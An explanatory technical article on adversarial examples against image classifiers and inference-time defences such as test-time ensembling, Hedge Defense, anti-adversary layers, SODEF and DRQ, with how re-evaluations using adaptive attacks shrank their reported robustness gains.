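# Improving adversarially trained image classifiers at inference time: class filtering, re-ranking and the evidence for the gains

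## Adversarial training, its attacks, and why inference might add accuracy

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Someone who knows the network can compute a change too faint for a person to notice that makes it label a cat as a dog, even though it classified the original picture correctly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The best-known remedy, adversarial training, adds such pictures to the training data. This helps a good deal, but the classifier still gets many attacked images wrong, and some unaltered ones too.

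Since 2021, several groups have tried to make adversarially trained classifiers more accurate without changing the trained network. They use extra computation at inference, when the network classifies each image. Judging whether this works requires some knowledge of how attackers make adversarial examples and how researchers measure resistance to them.

### What an attacker may do

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition. For a classifier f and an image x whose true class is y, an adversarial example is an image x′ close to x for which f(x′) ≠ y. This definition is untargeted, meaning any wrong class counts. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and needs f(x′) = t.

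The threat model defines how close an attacked image must stay to the original, using a norm and a radius ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single colour value, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can spread it thinly or concentrate it on a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, most tests use ℓ∞ with radius 8/255 or ℓ2 with radius 0.5. On ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand classes, the common choice is ℓ∞ with radius 4/255. Researchers call an attack a seen threat if it stays within the threat model used in training, and an unseen threat otherwise.

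Within the allowed region, the attacker looks for an image on which the classifier does badly. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the true class. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each step is:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵢ, y)) )

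The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack moves each value by the step size α in that direction, and Proj clips any value that has left the allowed range. The attack usually starts at a random point near x and repeats the step many times. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the probability of t rises.

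### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights, S the changes that the threat model allows, and E the average over images and their classes. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights using the altered images with their correct labels.

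PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change, but experiments suggest it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. On attacked images, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, because an attack that fails on an image does not prove that every attack would fail.

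Clean accuracy falls because adversarial training may need a far more complex boundary between classes than ordinary training does. The boundary must separate the small boxes around the training images as well as the images themselves. A network without the capacity to represent that boundary loses accuracy on ordinary images. In the most extreme cases Mądry and colleagues saw, small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks could learn the task from unaltered images.

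Larger networks have reduced this loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. The adversarially trained models' average clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 gap grows slightly, to 7.9.

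### Measuring robustness with AutoAttack

PGD can stall when its step size is fixed, and a researcher who tests a defence with a badly tuned attack will overestimate the defence's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* so that researchers wouldn't have to tune attacks themselves. It runs four attacks with preset settings and counts an image as robustly classified only if all four fail.

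Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. APGD begins with steps as large as 2ε. At set checkpoints it tests whether the loss is still rising often enough, and if not, it halves the step and restarts from the best image found so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. That loss has a known weakness: when a network gives the true class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow even if a successful change exists. The other version therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

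DLR = −(s − r) / (z₁ − z₃)

The logits are the scores that a network computes before it converts them to probabilities. Here s is the score of the true class, r the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflated confidence no longer flattens the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. One CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

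The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed radius. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is useful against networks whose gradients are misleading. It tries random changes, keeps the ones that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the classifier. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 published models without random components, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them.

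### The hope behind a second look

All of these figures depend only on the class with the highest probability. Consider an invented example, a cat picture and a classifier with five classes:

| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Fox | Frog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| After the attack | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The attack has succeeded, so the image counts as an error in robust accuracy, but the true class, cat, is still ranked second. Top-k accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the k highest-ranked, so this image is a failure for k = 1 and a success for k = 2. A slower procedure that could separate cat from dog on this image would recover the right answer without retraining. Top-k accuracy on attacked images is the upper limit on the accuracy of any procedure that only reorders the top k classes.

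There is some reason to expect adversarially trained networks to produce near misses of this kind. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reaches much lower losses on them than on ordinarily trained networks. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, so a lower loss means a higher probability for the true class. In the table, the loss after the attack is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. Any class with a probability above one third must be in the top two, because two classes ranked above it would push the total past 1. On an ordinary network, the same attack might leave cat with a probability of 0.001, and its rank would then carry little information. This argument relies on losses, though, so the actual ranks still need measuring.

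Retraining also takes a lot of compute, which makes improving a model at inference time more appealing. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) says adversarial training is hard to scale up because of the repeated attacks inside the training loop.

Re-ranking uses the same network that produced the original ranking, so it can help only if the extra computation extracts information that a single forward pass leaves unused. One candidate is how stable each class remains under further small changes to the image. Another is how much the image must change to become a convincing member of each class. This is a plausible clue because adversarially trained networks tend to have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following the gradient towards a class adds features that people recognise as that class. Either test can require many gradient steps for every class considered, which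 is slow with ten classes and much slower with a thousand.

### Attacking the classifier or the whole method

The invented probabilities above came from an attack that only had to make the classifier rank dog above cat. An attacker who expects a second check at inference time has a different aim, and a small example shows how much this can change a test result.

Suppose an image consists of a single number, 3, and shows a cat. The base classifier (the trained network used alone) outputs "cat" for numbers below 4 and "dog" otherwise. An inference-time method moves this border to a better position, 5. The attacker may shift the number by up to 2.5.

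An attack on the base classifier ignores the rest of the method. It might stop at 4.1, just past the border (AutoAttack also does not try to go further once the classifier errs). The full method then outputs cat for 4.1, and the researcher records a rescue. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the method. The attacker might simply keep pushing against the base classifier to the edge of the allowed radius, at 5.5, where the full method also fails. An end-to-end attack is an adaptive attack that follows the gradient of the whole method's final output with respect to the input.

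When the input is a single number, both adaptive attacks arrive at 5.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a direction that fools the base classifier need not fool the full method, so a stronger attack on the base classifier can miss failures that an end-to-end attack would find. The method can still correct some of the base classifier's errors under any attack. With a radius of 1.5, for example, the attacker could get no further than 4.5, where the base classifier fails but the method still outputs cat.

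Past results give reason to doubt new defences. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them, although almost all had already been tested with some form of adaptive attack. They advise attacking the entire defence wherever gradients can pass through it. Where a component blocks gradients, an attacker can use BPDA, which keeps the real component when computing the output but substitutes a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient. They also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own.

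### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists robust classifiers with their AutoAttack results and any lower figures from stronger attacks. In April 2026, the best model on its CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The leaderboard is somewhat out of date; Bunzel found that its newest model dated from 2024. At AAAI 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Small networks are still much less robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast, low-compute form of adversarial training.

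The table places some older classifiers next to these. The models labelled "robustness library" belong to a public release from 2019.

| Classifier | Data and threat model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| Robustness library, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.03% | 49.25% | RobustBench |
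| WideResNet-28-10 with synthetic images, 2021 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.33% | 60.73% | RobustBench |
| WideResNet-70-16 with extra data, 2021 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 92.23% | 66.56% | RobustBench |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| Vision transformer ViT-L/2, 2025 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| Robustness library | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 90.83% | 69.24% | Croce and Hein |
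| Robustness library | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.6% | Croce and Hein |
| MeanSparse with Swin-L, 2024 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The highest ImageNet figure on the leaderboard, 62.12%, is for a network that uses MeanSparse, but it comes from AutoAttack alone and may be too high. MeanSparse is an operator added to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-10, it raised the 2024 WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack using APGD and BPDA reduced the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the modified network at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adaptive attack, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified network.

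MeanSparse is eligible for the RobustBench ranking. RobustBench excludes models that run an optimisation loop during inference, on the grounds that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. This rules out methods that search over each image before choosing a class, so the evidence for them has to come from their developers' own tests and outside re-evaluations.

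## The first inference-time methods and their re-evaluation, 2021 to 2022

In 2021, three papers proposed different ways to use extra computation at inference. One averages the classifier's output over several versions of the image. The other two search for a change to the image that should make it easier to classify. All three reported higher robust accuracy without retraining, with gains ranging from about 2 to almost 20 percentage points. The smallest gain comes from the soundest test. A re-evaluation in 2022 found that the largest gain disappeared completely.

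### Averaging over flips and crops

Researchers usually flip and crop training images at random so that an image classifier learns to recognize mirrored or slightly shifted objects. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) applied the same changes at inference. Their method, test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), makes a fixed set of copies of each image, some mirrored and others cropped. To crop an image, TTE adds a border of four blank pixels on every side and cuts out a window of the original size, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels. The network scores the original and every copy, and TTE picks the class with the highest average score.

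Each copy requires one more forward pass. On CIFAR-10, TTE raised the robust accuracy of seven adversarially trained classifiers by an average of 2.04 points (range 1.26 to 2.74). On three CIFAR-100 classifiers, the average gain was 1.29 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers used TRADES, a version of adversarial training whose loss also penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version. Its robust accuracy rose from 53.11% to 55.49% with seven copies, and mirroring alone raised it by 1.70 points. These figures are for the best set of copies for each classifier, so a set chosen in advance would probably gain a little less.

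Pérez and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the whole method, not just the base classifier. This is unusually easy with TTE because flipping and cropping only move colour values to new positions and the copies are the same every time, so an attack can compute exact gradients through the full procedure. The team also looked for signs that TTE was merely hiding useful gradients. On a smaller network, accuracy fell to 0.01% when they raised the attack radius to 64/255, which is reassuring because an attack that large should almost always succeed. Gradient-based attacks also did more damage than the gradient-free Square Attack.

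The gain from TTE depends on how the network was trained. Replacing the flips and crops with a blur not used in the TRADES classifier's training lowered its robust accuracy from 53.11% to between 45.71% and 50.21%, depending on the strength of the blur. A TRADES classifier trained without crops lost between 1.6 and 7.3 points when TTE added crops at inference. TTE seems to work by pooling views that the network already handles well, which may be why the gain is modest.

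Cohen and Giryes (2021), in *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, extended this approach with random changes in colour, position, blur and noise, and replaced the average with a random forest, a vote among many decision trees. The network's weights stay fixed, but the method requires training the forest on the network's outputs for clean and attacked images.

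### Hedge Defense

In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) searched for a helpful change to each image, whereas averaging uses views fixed in advance. They had noticed that, for many attacks, adding random noise to the attacked image often returns an adversarially trained classifier to the correct class. On a TRADES classifier, noise cut the success rate of Square Attack from 40.55% to 32.21%, but it generally changed PGD's by less than 4 points.

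Their method, Hedge Defense, replaces the noise with an attack on every class at once:

x_hed = argmax over x″ in B(x′, ε_d) of Σ_c L(f(x″), c)

Here x′ is the incoming image, which may or may not be adversarial, and B(x′, ε_d) is the set of images within a radius ε_d of it. L is cross-entropy, and the sum runs over all C classes. The search starts from a random point in that set and takes 20 gradient steps of size 4/255 to raise the summed loss. The radius is 8/255, the same as the attacker's. The network then classifies the final image. Hedge Defense is almost identical to PGD, except that it doesn't need the true class.

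Raising the loss of every class sounds self-defeating, since the probabilities must add up to 1 and all of them cannot fall together. A short calculation shows what the search really does:

Σ_c L(f(x″), c) = −Σ_c ln f_c(x″) = C · KL(u ‖ f(x″)) + C ln C

In this equation, u is the uniform prediction, which gives every class the probability 1/C, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The last term is the same for every image, so Hedge Defense changes the image to move the network's prediction away from uniform, where it is most uncertain. In the invented five-class cat example, the sum was about 10.9 before the attack and 10.2 after it, and a uniform prediction would give 8.0. Wu and colleagues argue that attacks tend to leave the prediction uncertain, and that moving away from uncertainty may restore the confident prediction for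 the original image.

Making a prediction more confident could also favor "dog". The proposed reason why the true class should gain instead is based on the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast a function can change as its input changes. Adversarial training keeps the loss of the true class nearly flat around each training image, but it does not do this for the wrong classes. The same small step should then raise the loss of "dog" a lot and the loss of "cat" only a little. As the probability of "dog" falls, the probability of "cat" can rise.

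The Hedge Defense paper illustrates this with a model that has two classes and a single input number. The true border between the classes is at 0, but the learned border has shifted to a small positive number ζ. An attacker moves a positive example down until it lands between 0 and ζ, where the learned classifier gets it wrong. Hedge Defense moves the number away from 0 and past ζ, and the classifier gets it right. If the true class had the steeper score, the search would push the number in the wrong direction. The model favors the method because it assumes that the learned scores change slope exactly at the true border, even though the learned border has shifted.

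It also matters that the scores in this model are not probabilities. With probabilities and only two classes, the sum would be −ln p − ln(1 − p), which grows as p moves away from one half, so small steps that increase the sum would strengthen whichever class was already ahead. On a real classifier, a correction therefore has to come from the presence of other classes, a random start, or a step large enough to cross the border.

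There is direct evidence, however, that wrong predictions on attacked images are much less stable than correct ones. PGD fooled a TRADES classifier on 2,908 of the 8,492 test images that it had classified correctly. Attacking those wrong predictions changed 2,889 of them, and 1,928 returned to the true class. A second attack on the 5,584 correct predictions that had survived the first changed only 2,551. DRQ, a method from 2022, uses this difference more directly by choosing the class whose region is most stable.

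The measured gains varied enormously with the attack. The table gives the results for one CIFAR-10 classifier, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra data.

| Attack on the base classifier | Base classifier | With Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 89.48% | 89.16% |
| PGD | 66.59% | 69.04% |
| AutoAttack | 63.24% | 70.07% |
| Square Attack | 69.07% | 81.11% |
| FAB | 63.77% | 80.15% |
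| Worst case over nine attacks | 63.22% | 65.70% |

The paper itself explains the large gains against FAB and Square Attack. FAB keeps its changes minimal and Square Attack stops at its first success, so both leave the image just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can restore the correct label. Random noise alone raised an ordinary network's accuracy against FAB from 0.04% to 84.37%. Because that network had almost no robustness, the increase reflects the weakness of the attack rather than the strength of the classifier. Worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as a failure if any one of nine attacks succeeds, is a fairer measure, and it rose by 2.5 points.

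Even the worst case uses only attacks on the base classifier. Wu and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that a defence should never interfere with how the attack is made. They also reported that adding a defensive step during the attack made the attack much weaker, with robust accuracy above 80%. Their position reverses the usual advice to attack the entire defence. In an appendix, they did attack the full method on one classifier, and its accuracy fell only from 66.38% to 65.78%. But that attack did not account for the random starting point of the defensive search.

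### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, a team that overlaps with the one behind TTE, reported far larger gains with a simpler search. An attack lowers the classifier's confidence in a class, so their method raises it again before the final prediction:

g(x) = f(x + γ), where γ = argmin over ζ of L(f(x + ζ), ŷ(x))

The base classifier f first predicts a class ŷ(x) for the image. The method then takes two gradient steps on the image to lower the loss for that class, and f classifies the result. Each step changes a colour value by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Together, the two steps can change a value by up to 0.3, more than nine times the attacker's radius of 8/255.

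The search targets the class that the base classifier already predicts. If an attack has made the classifier label a cat as "dog", the method makes the image more doglike and outputs "dog" with greater confidence. It therefore cannot correct the base classifier's errors, and any gain in robust accuracy must come from preventing the attacker from finding a successful change.

AutoAttack seemed to have trouble finding perturbations that fooled the full method. Even with access to the method's gradients, it left one CIFAR-10 classifier with 79.21% accuracy, compared with 60.53% for the base classifier. The average gain under attack was about 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged.

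The paper also notes that an attacker can defeat the method by ignoring the extra layer and finding an image that fools the base classifier, since the same image will fool the full method. Alfarra and colleagues called this the least realistic setting. They argued that attacks without access to a model's internals matter more in practice, because many commercial services show users only the model's outputs. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that one such attack, SimBA, needs more queries to fool the full method than to fool the base classifier.

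### Nine defences under stronger attacks

In a 2022 ICML paper, Croce and colleagues re-tested Hedge Defense, the anti-adversary layer and seven other defences that run an iterative computation at inference. Some of the nine alter the image before the network classifies it, and others adjust the network's internal state. The study did not include TTE, which involves no iterative computation. The main comparison used CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, with a radius of 8/255 for all but one defence.

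The study assumed an attacker who knows the inference procedure and all the weights, including those of any helper network. If a defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows how it draws them but not which ones it will draw. The team studied how each defence works before choosing an attack for it. Most attacks used APGD, often with BPDA to get a usable gradient through steps that block it. For randomised defences, they added expectation over transformation (EOT), which runs the defence several times with different random numbers and averages the gradients.

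The table shows each paper's reported robust accuracy, the re-test result, and the base classifier's robust accuracy. Inference time is relative to the base classifier's.

| Defence | What it does at inference | Inference time | Reported | Re-tested | Base classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes the features through a stabilising layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Hedge Defense | Raises the loss of all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
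| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-Purifier | Makes the image look less attacked to a second network | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purification | Restores structure typical of natural images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Denoising with a generative model | Adds noise, then removes it in steps | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
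| ATLD+ | Makes the image look clean to a second network | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Self-supervised purification | Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Closed-loop control (radius 2/255) | Corrects the network's internal activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

For closed-loop control, 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues measured when they repeated the original test. The paper itself had claimed 50%.

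The first five defences in the table start from an adversarially trained classifier, and none improved on it. Four scored 1.0 to 5.5 points below their base classifier, but several of these tests used only 1,000 images, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that a defence does harm. The other four defences start from classifiers with little or no robustness, and they added some. The best reached 33.7% with 176 times the computation, but ordinary adversarial training does much better in a single forward pass.

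The measured gain from Hedge Defense depends heavily on the attack, even for the same classifier. The base classifier's robust accuracy was 63.0%. When the team attacked it with default APGD and gave the resulting images to Hedge Defense, accuracy was 69.2%, an apparent gain of more than 6 points. They then changed the attack so that it always returned the image with the highest loss, and accuracy dropped to 65.9%, very close to the figure that Wu and colleagues had reported. They also attacked the full method with BPDA, averaging the gradient over four random starts. To save time, they used only 5 steps of the defensive search while making the images, but they tested the images on the full 20 steps. Accuracy was 61.0% when they counted an image as an error if either this attack or the previous one succeeded. On two other classifiers, the same procedure gave 59.2% and 45.2%, compared with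 59.2% and 45.0% without Hedge Defense.

The anti-adversary layer's results needed a different explanation, because AutoAttack had already targeted the full method. After the layer moves the image two steps towards the predicted class, the network is highly confident almost everywhere, so small changes to the image barely affect the loss. This hinders PGD and also Square Attack, which relies on changes in the network's scores. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that uses only the final label. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS brought both the full method and the base classifier to 66.6%, so the layer's advantage against attackers without inside knowledge disappears when they don't use the scores.

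Even 66.6% overestimates the method's robustness, because RayS is a fairly weak attack. When the team attacked the base classifier with APGD and tested the full method on the same images, both had an accuracy of 63.7%. The layer doesn't change the predicted class, apart from rare numerical errors, so the 60.53% accuracy of the base classifier under AutoAttack should also hold for the full method.

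### SODEF and the trouble with transferred images

A transfer attack makes adversarial images against one model and tests them on another. This is an obvious way to test an inference-time method because the base classifier is fast to attack and has clean gradients. The re-test of SODEF shows how such a test can go wrong even when it uses AutoAttack, the standard tool.

SODEF comes from Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*. A trained network first turns the image into a list of features, z(0). An additional layer treats those features as the starting point of a differential equation:

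dz(t)/dt = f_θ(z(t))

A numerical solver follows the equation up to a time T, and a final layer classifies the end point z(T). At an equilibrium point the right-hand side is zero, so features that start there stay there. The equilibrium is stable if features that start nearby drift towards it. This holds if all the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of f_θ have negative real parts at that point. Computing eigenvalues is slow for large matrices, so training encourages a simpler condition that guarantees stability: every diagonal entry is negative, and its absolute value is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

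If clean images have features near stable points, a small change caused by an attack should shrink as the solver runs. Kang and colleagues also fixed the final layer so that the directions for different classes are as far apart as possible, which leaves more room around each stable point. The argument covers only small changes to the features, because a change large enough to carry them into another class's neighbourhood would make them settle at the wrong point.

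SODEF's reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% with a TRADES classifier as the base, compared with 53.69% for the base classifier alone. Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer test on 1,000 images. The base classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.9%, and SODEF's accuracy on the same images was 60.9%, a gain of 7 points.

The problem is that AutoAttack returns the clean image both when the classifier already misclassifies it and when all the attacks fail. This doesn't affect the measured robust accuracy of the attacked model, which only requires counting errors, but it matters a great deal when someone gives the images to another model.

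The TRADES classifier gets about 85% of clean images right, so it misclassified some 150 of the 1,000 before any attack. Under attack it still got about 539 right, which means AutoAttack caused errors on roughly 310. Only those 310 images were altered, so SODEF was tested on about 690 unmodified images and 310 attacked ones. An attack that almost succeeded against the base classifier might well succeed against SODEF, whose boundary between classes lies in a slightly different place, but the test left out all of those attempts.

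The 310 altered images were also weaker than they could have been. Once AutoAttack has caused an error, it does not go on to increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. Many of its images therefore lie only just past the border, like the 4.1 in the one-number example, and a slight shift of the border is enough to make the classifier label them correctly.

To remove both effects, the team ran APGD on the base classifier for 100 steps with three different losses, using no information about SODEF. They kept the images with the highest loss, whether or not those images had fooled the base classifier. SODEF's accuracy on them was 52.2%, below the base classifier's 53.9%.

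| SODEF on a TRADES classifier, 1,000 images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base classifier under AutoAttack | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| SODEF on transferred AutoAttack images | 60.9% | 66.8% |
| SODEF on transferred APGD images with the highest loss | 52.2% | 58.2% |

The same thing happened with a larger network, whose base accuracy was 66.56%. SODEF reportedly raised this to 71.28%, but transferred images with the highest loss reduced it to 65.02%, and also counting AutoAttack's successes reduced it to 64.20%.

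Transferred AutoAttack images can make AutoAttack look weaker than PGD in published results, although AutoAttack contains an improved version of PGD and ought to be stronger. The paper on contrastive purification reported 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.64% under PGD with 50 steps. In the Hedge Defense paper, the largest base classifier had lower accuracy under AutoAttack (66.16%) than under PGD (69.16%), but with the defence its accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (72.66%) than under PGD (71.43%).

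### How to test such a method

Based on these findings, Croce and colleagues recommended that researchers transferring an attack pass on the image with the highest loss, even if the attack failed, and also try other robust classifiers as sources. Researchers can use black-box attacks such as Square Attack and RayS to check whether the full method does better than its base classifier. The main test, they said, should be a strong gradient-based attack on the full method.

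If gradients do not pass through the method, they advise combining APGD with BPDA and trying more than one approximation. Against self-supervised purification, for example, they averaged the gradients over all the defence's intermediate images instead of using only the last one, and accuracy fell to 3.7%. Attacks on random methods should use EOT or a fixed random seed. The final step is an attack designed for the particular defence, which should lower accuracy at least as much as the general attacks do. If it lowers accuracy less, as in the original papers on AID-Purifier and contrastive purification, it probably needs more work.

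Researchers have followed this advice unevenly. The tests of TETRA and CODIP, two later methods that re-rank candidate classes, used attacks on the base classifier. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects the image features of the vision-language model CLIP, includes two attacks designed against its own method. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports a combination of BPDA and EOT alongside its main results.

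*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still tests its method on AutoAttack images transferred from a separate network. The attack reduced that network's accuracy to 0%, so AutoAttack had no failed attempts to replace with clean images. The paper limits its claims to transferred attacks of this kind. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that another common attack setting, input diversity, which resizes the image during an attack, can make attacks transferred from robust classifiers look weaker than they are.

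Despite their results, Croce and colleagues considered optimisation at inference a promising direction. Nine failures do not rule out the idea, and a defence that adapts to each input has options that a fixed network lacks. They asked researchers to report how much computation a defence needs alongside any gain, and suggested that the added computation could even be an advantage if it forced attackers to use still more. Attackers can avoid that extra computation, though, whenever images made against the base classifier alone are enough, as they were for SODEF and the anti-adversary layer.

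## DRQ, 2022: choosing the class whose region is most stable

The Hedge Defense experiments showed that an adversarially trained classifier's wrong predictions on attacked images are much less stable than its correct ones. Decision Region Quantification (DRQ) uses this difference to choose a class. For every class, it finds a nearby image that the network confidently assigns to that class, attacks that image, and records how much confidence is left. It then outputs the class with the most confidence left, even if the network had ranked another class first.

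Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues presented DRQ at ICML 2022 in *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification*. Croce and colleagues' re-evaluation of nine other defences, presented at the same conference, did not cover DRQ, so most of the evidence comes from the method's developers. They tested it more rigorously than most developers test their defences, using two attacks designed for DRQ and attempting to attack the whole method.

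### Local decision regions

Let fᵢ(x) be the probability that the network gives to class i for an image x, and F(x) the class with the highest probability. The decision region of class i is the set of all images that the network assigns to it:

Mᵢ = {x : F(x) = i}

This set may have several separate pieces. An image's local decision region is the connected piece that contains it, roughly all the images reachable from it by gradual changes without the prediction ever changing.

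An attacked cat picture that the network labels "dog" might lie in the main dog region or in a small pocket of "dog" surrounded by "cat". The network's output for the picture can be the same in both cases, but further small changes would soon move it out of the pocket. Schwinn and colleagues therefore call a decision robust if the network's confidence in the predicted class isn't considerably lower at any point close to the image. DRQ assumes that ordinary images lie in more robust regions than attacked or distorted ones. Earlier research suggests that this holds for adversarially trained networks. If it doesn't, the method would have little basis for choosing a better class.

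### Calibration, exploration and quantification

Calibration sets the radius R within which DRQ looks for alternatives:

R = min { ‖x − x̃‖ : F(x̃) ≠ F(x), maxⱼ fⱼ(x̃) ≥ c }

The radius is the distance to the nearest image that the network assigns to a different class with a confidence of at least c. DRQ finds it with the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the predicted class. DRQ adjusts the attack so that the new class must also reach confidence c. For networks without adversarial training, Schwinn and colleagues set c to the network's confidence in its original prediction.

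Exploration runs a targeted PGD attack towards each class i, where B(x, R) is the set of images within R of x and L is cross-entropy:

x̃ᵢ = argmin over x̃ in B(x, R) of L(f(x̃), i)

The search for class i looks for the image in range that the network most confidently classifies as i. If the network assigns no image in range to class i, DRQ drops that class. For the class the network already predicts, this search resembles the anti-adversary layer, but DRQ runs it for every class and then compares the results.

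Quantification runs an untargeted PGD attack on each of these examples, within a smaller radius αR, where α is between 0 and 1. The score of a class is the lowest confidence that the attack can find, and DRQ outputs the class with the highest score:

rᵢ = min over x̂ in B(x̃ᵢ, αR) of fᵢ(x̂)

F_DRQ(x) = argmax over i of rᵢ

On CIFAR-10, DRQ runs ten targeted and ten untargeted attacks per image. Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 gradient steps per attack, which comes to 400 steps per image. DRQ takes more than a hundred times as long as one forward pass. Every attack has a fixed starting point, so DRQ always gives the same answer for the same image. This makes it easier to test than Hedge Defense, whose search starts from a random point.

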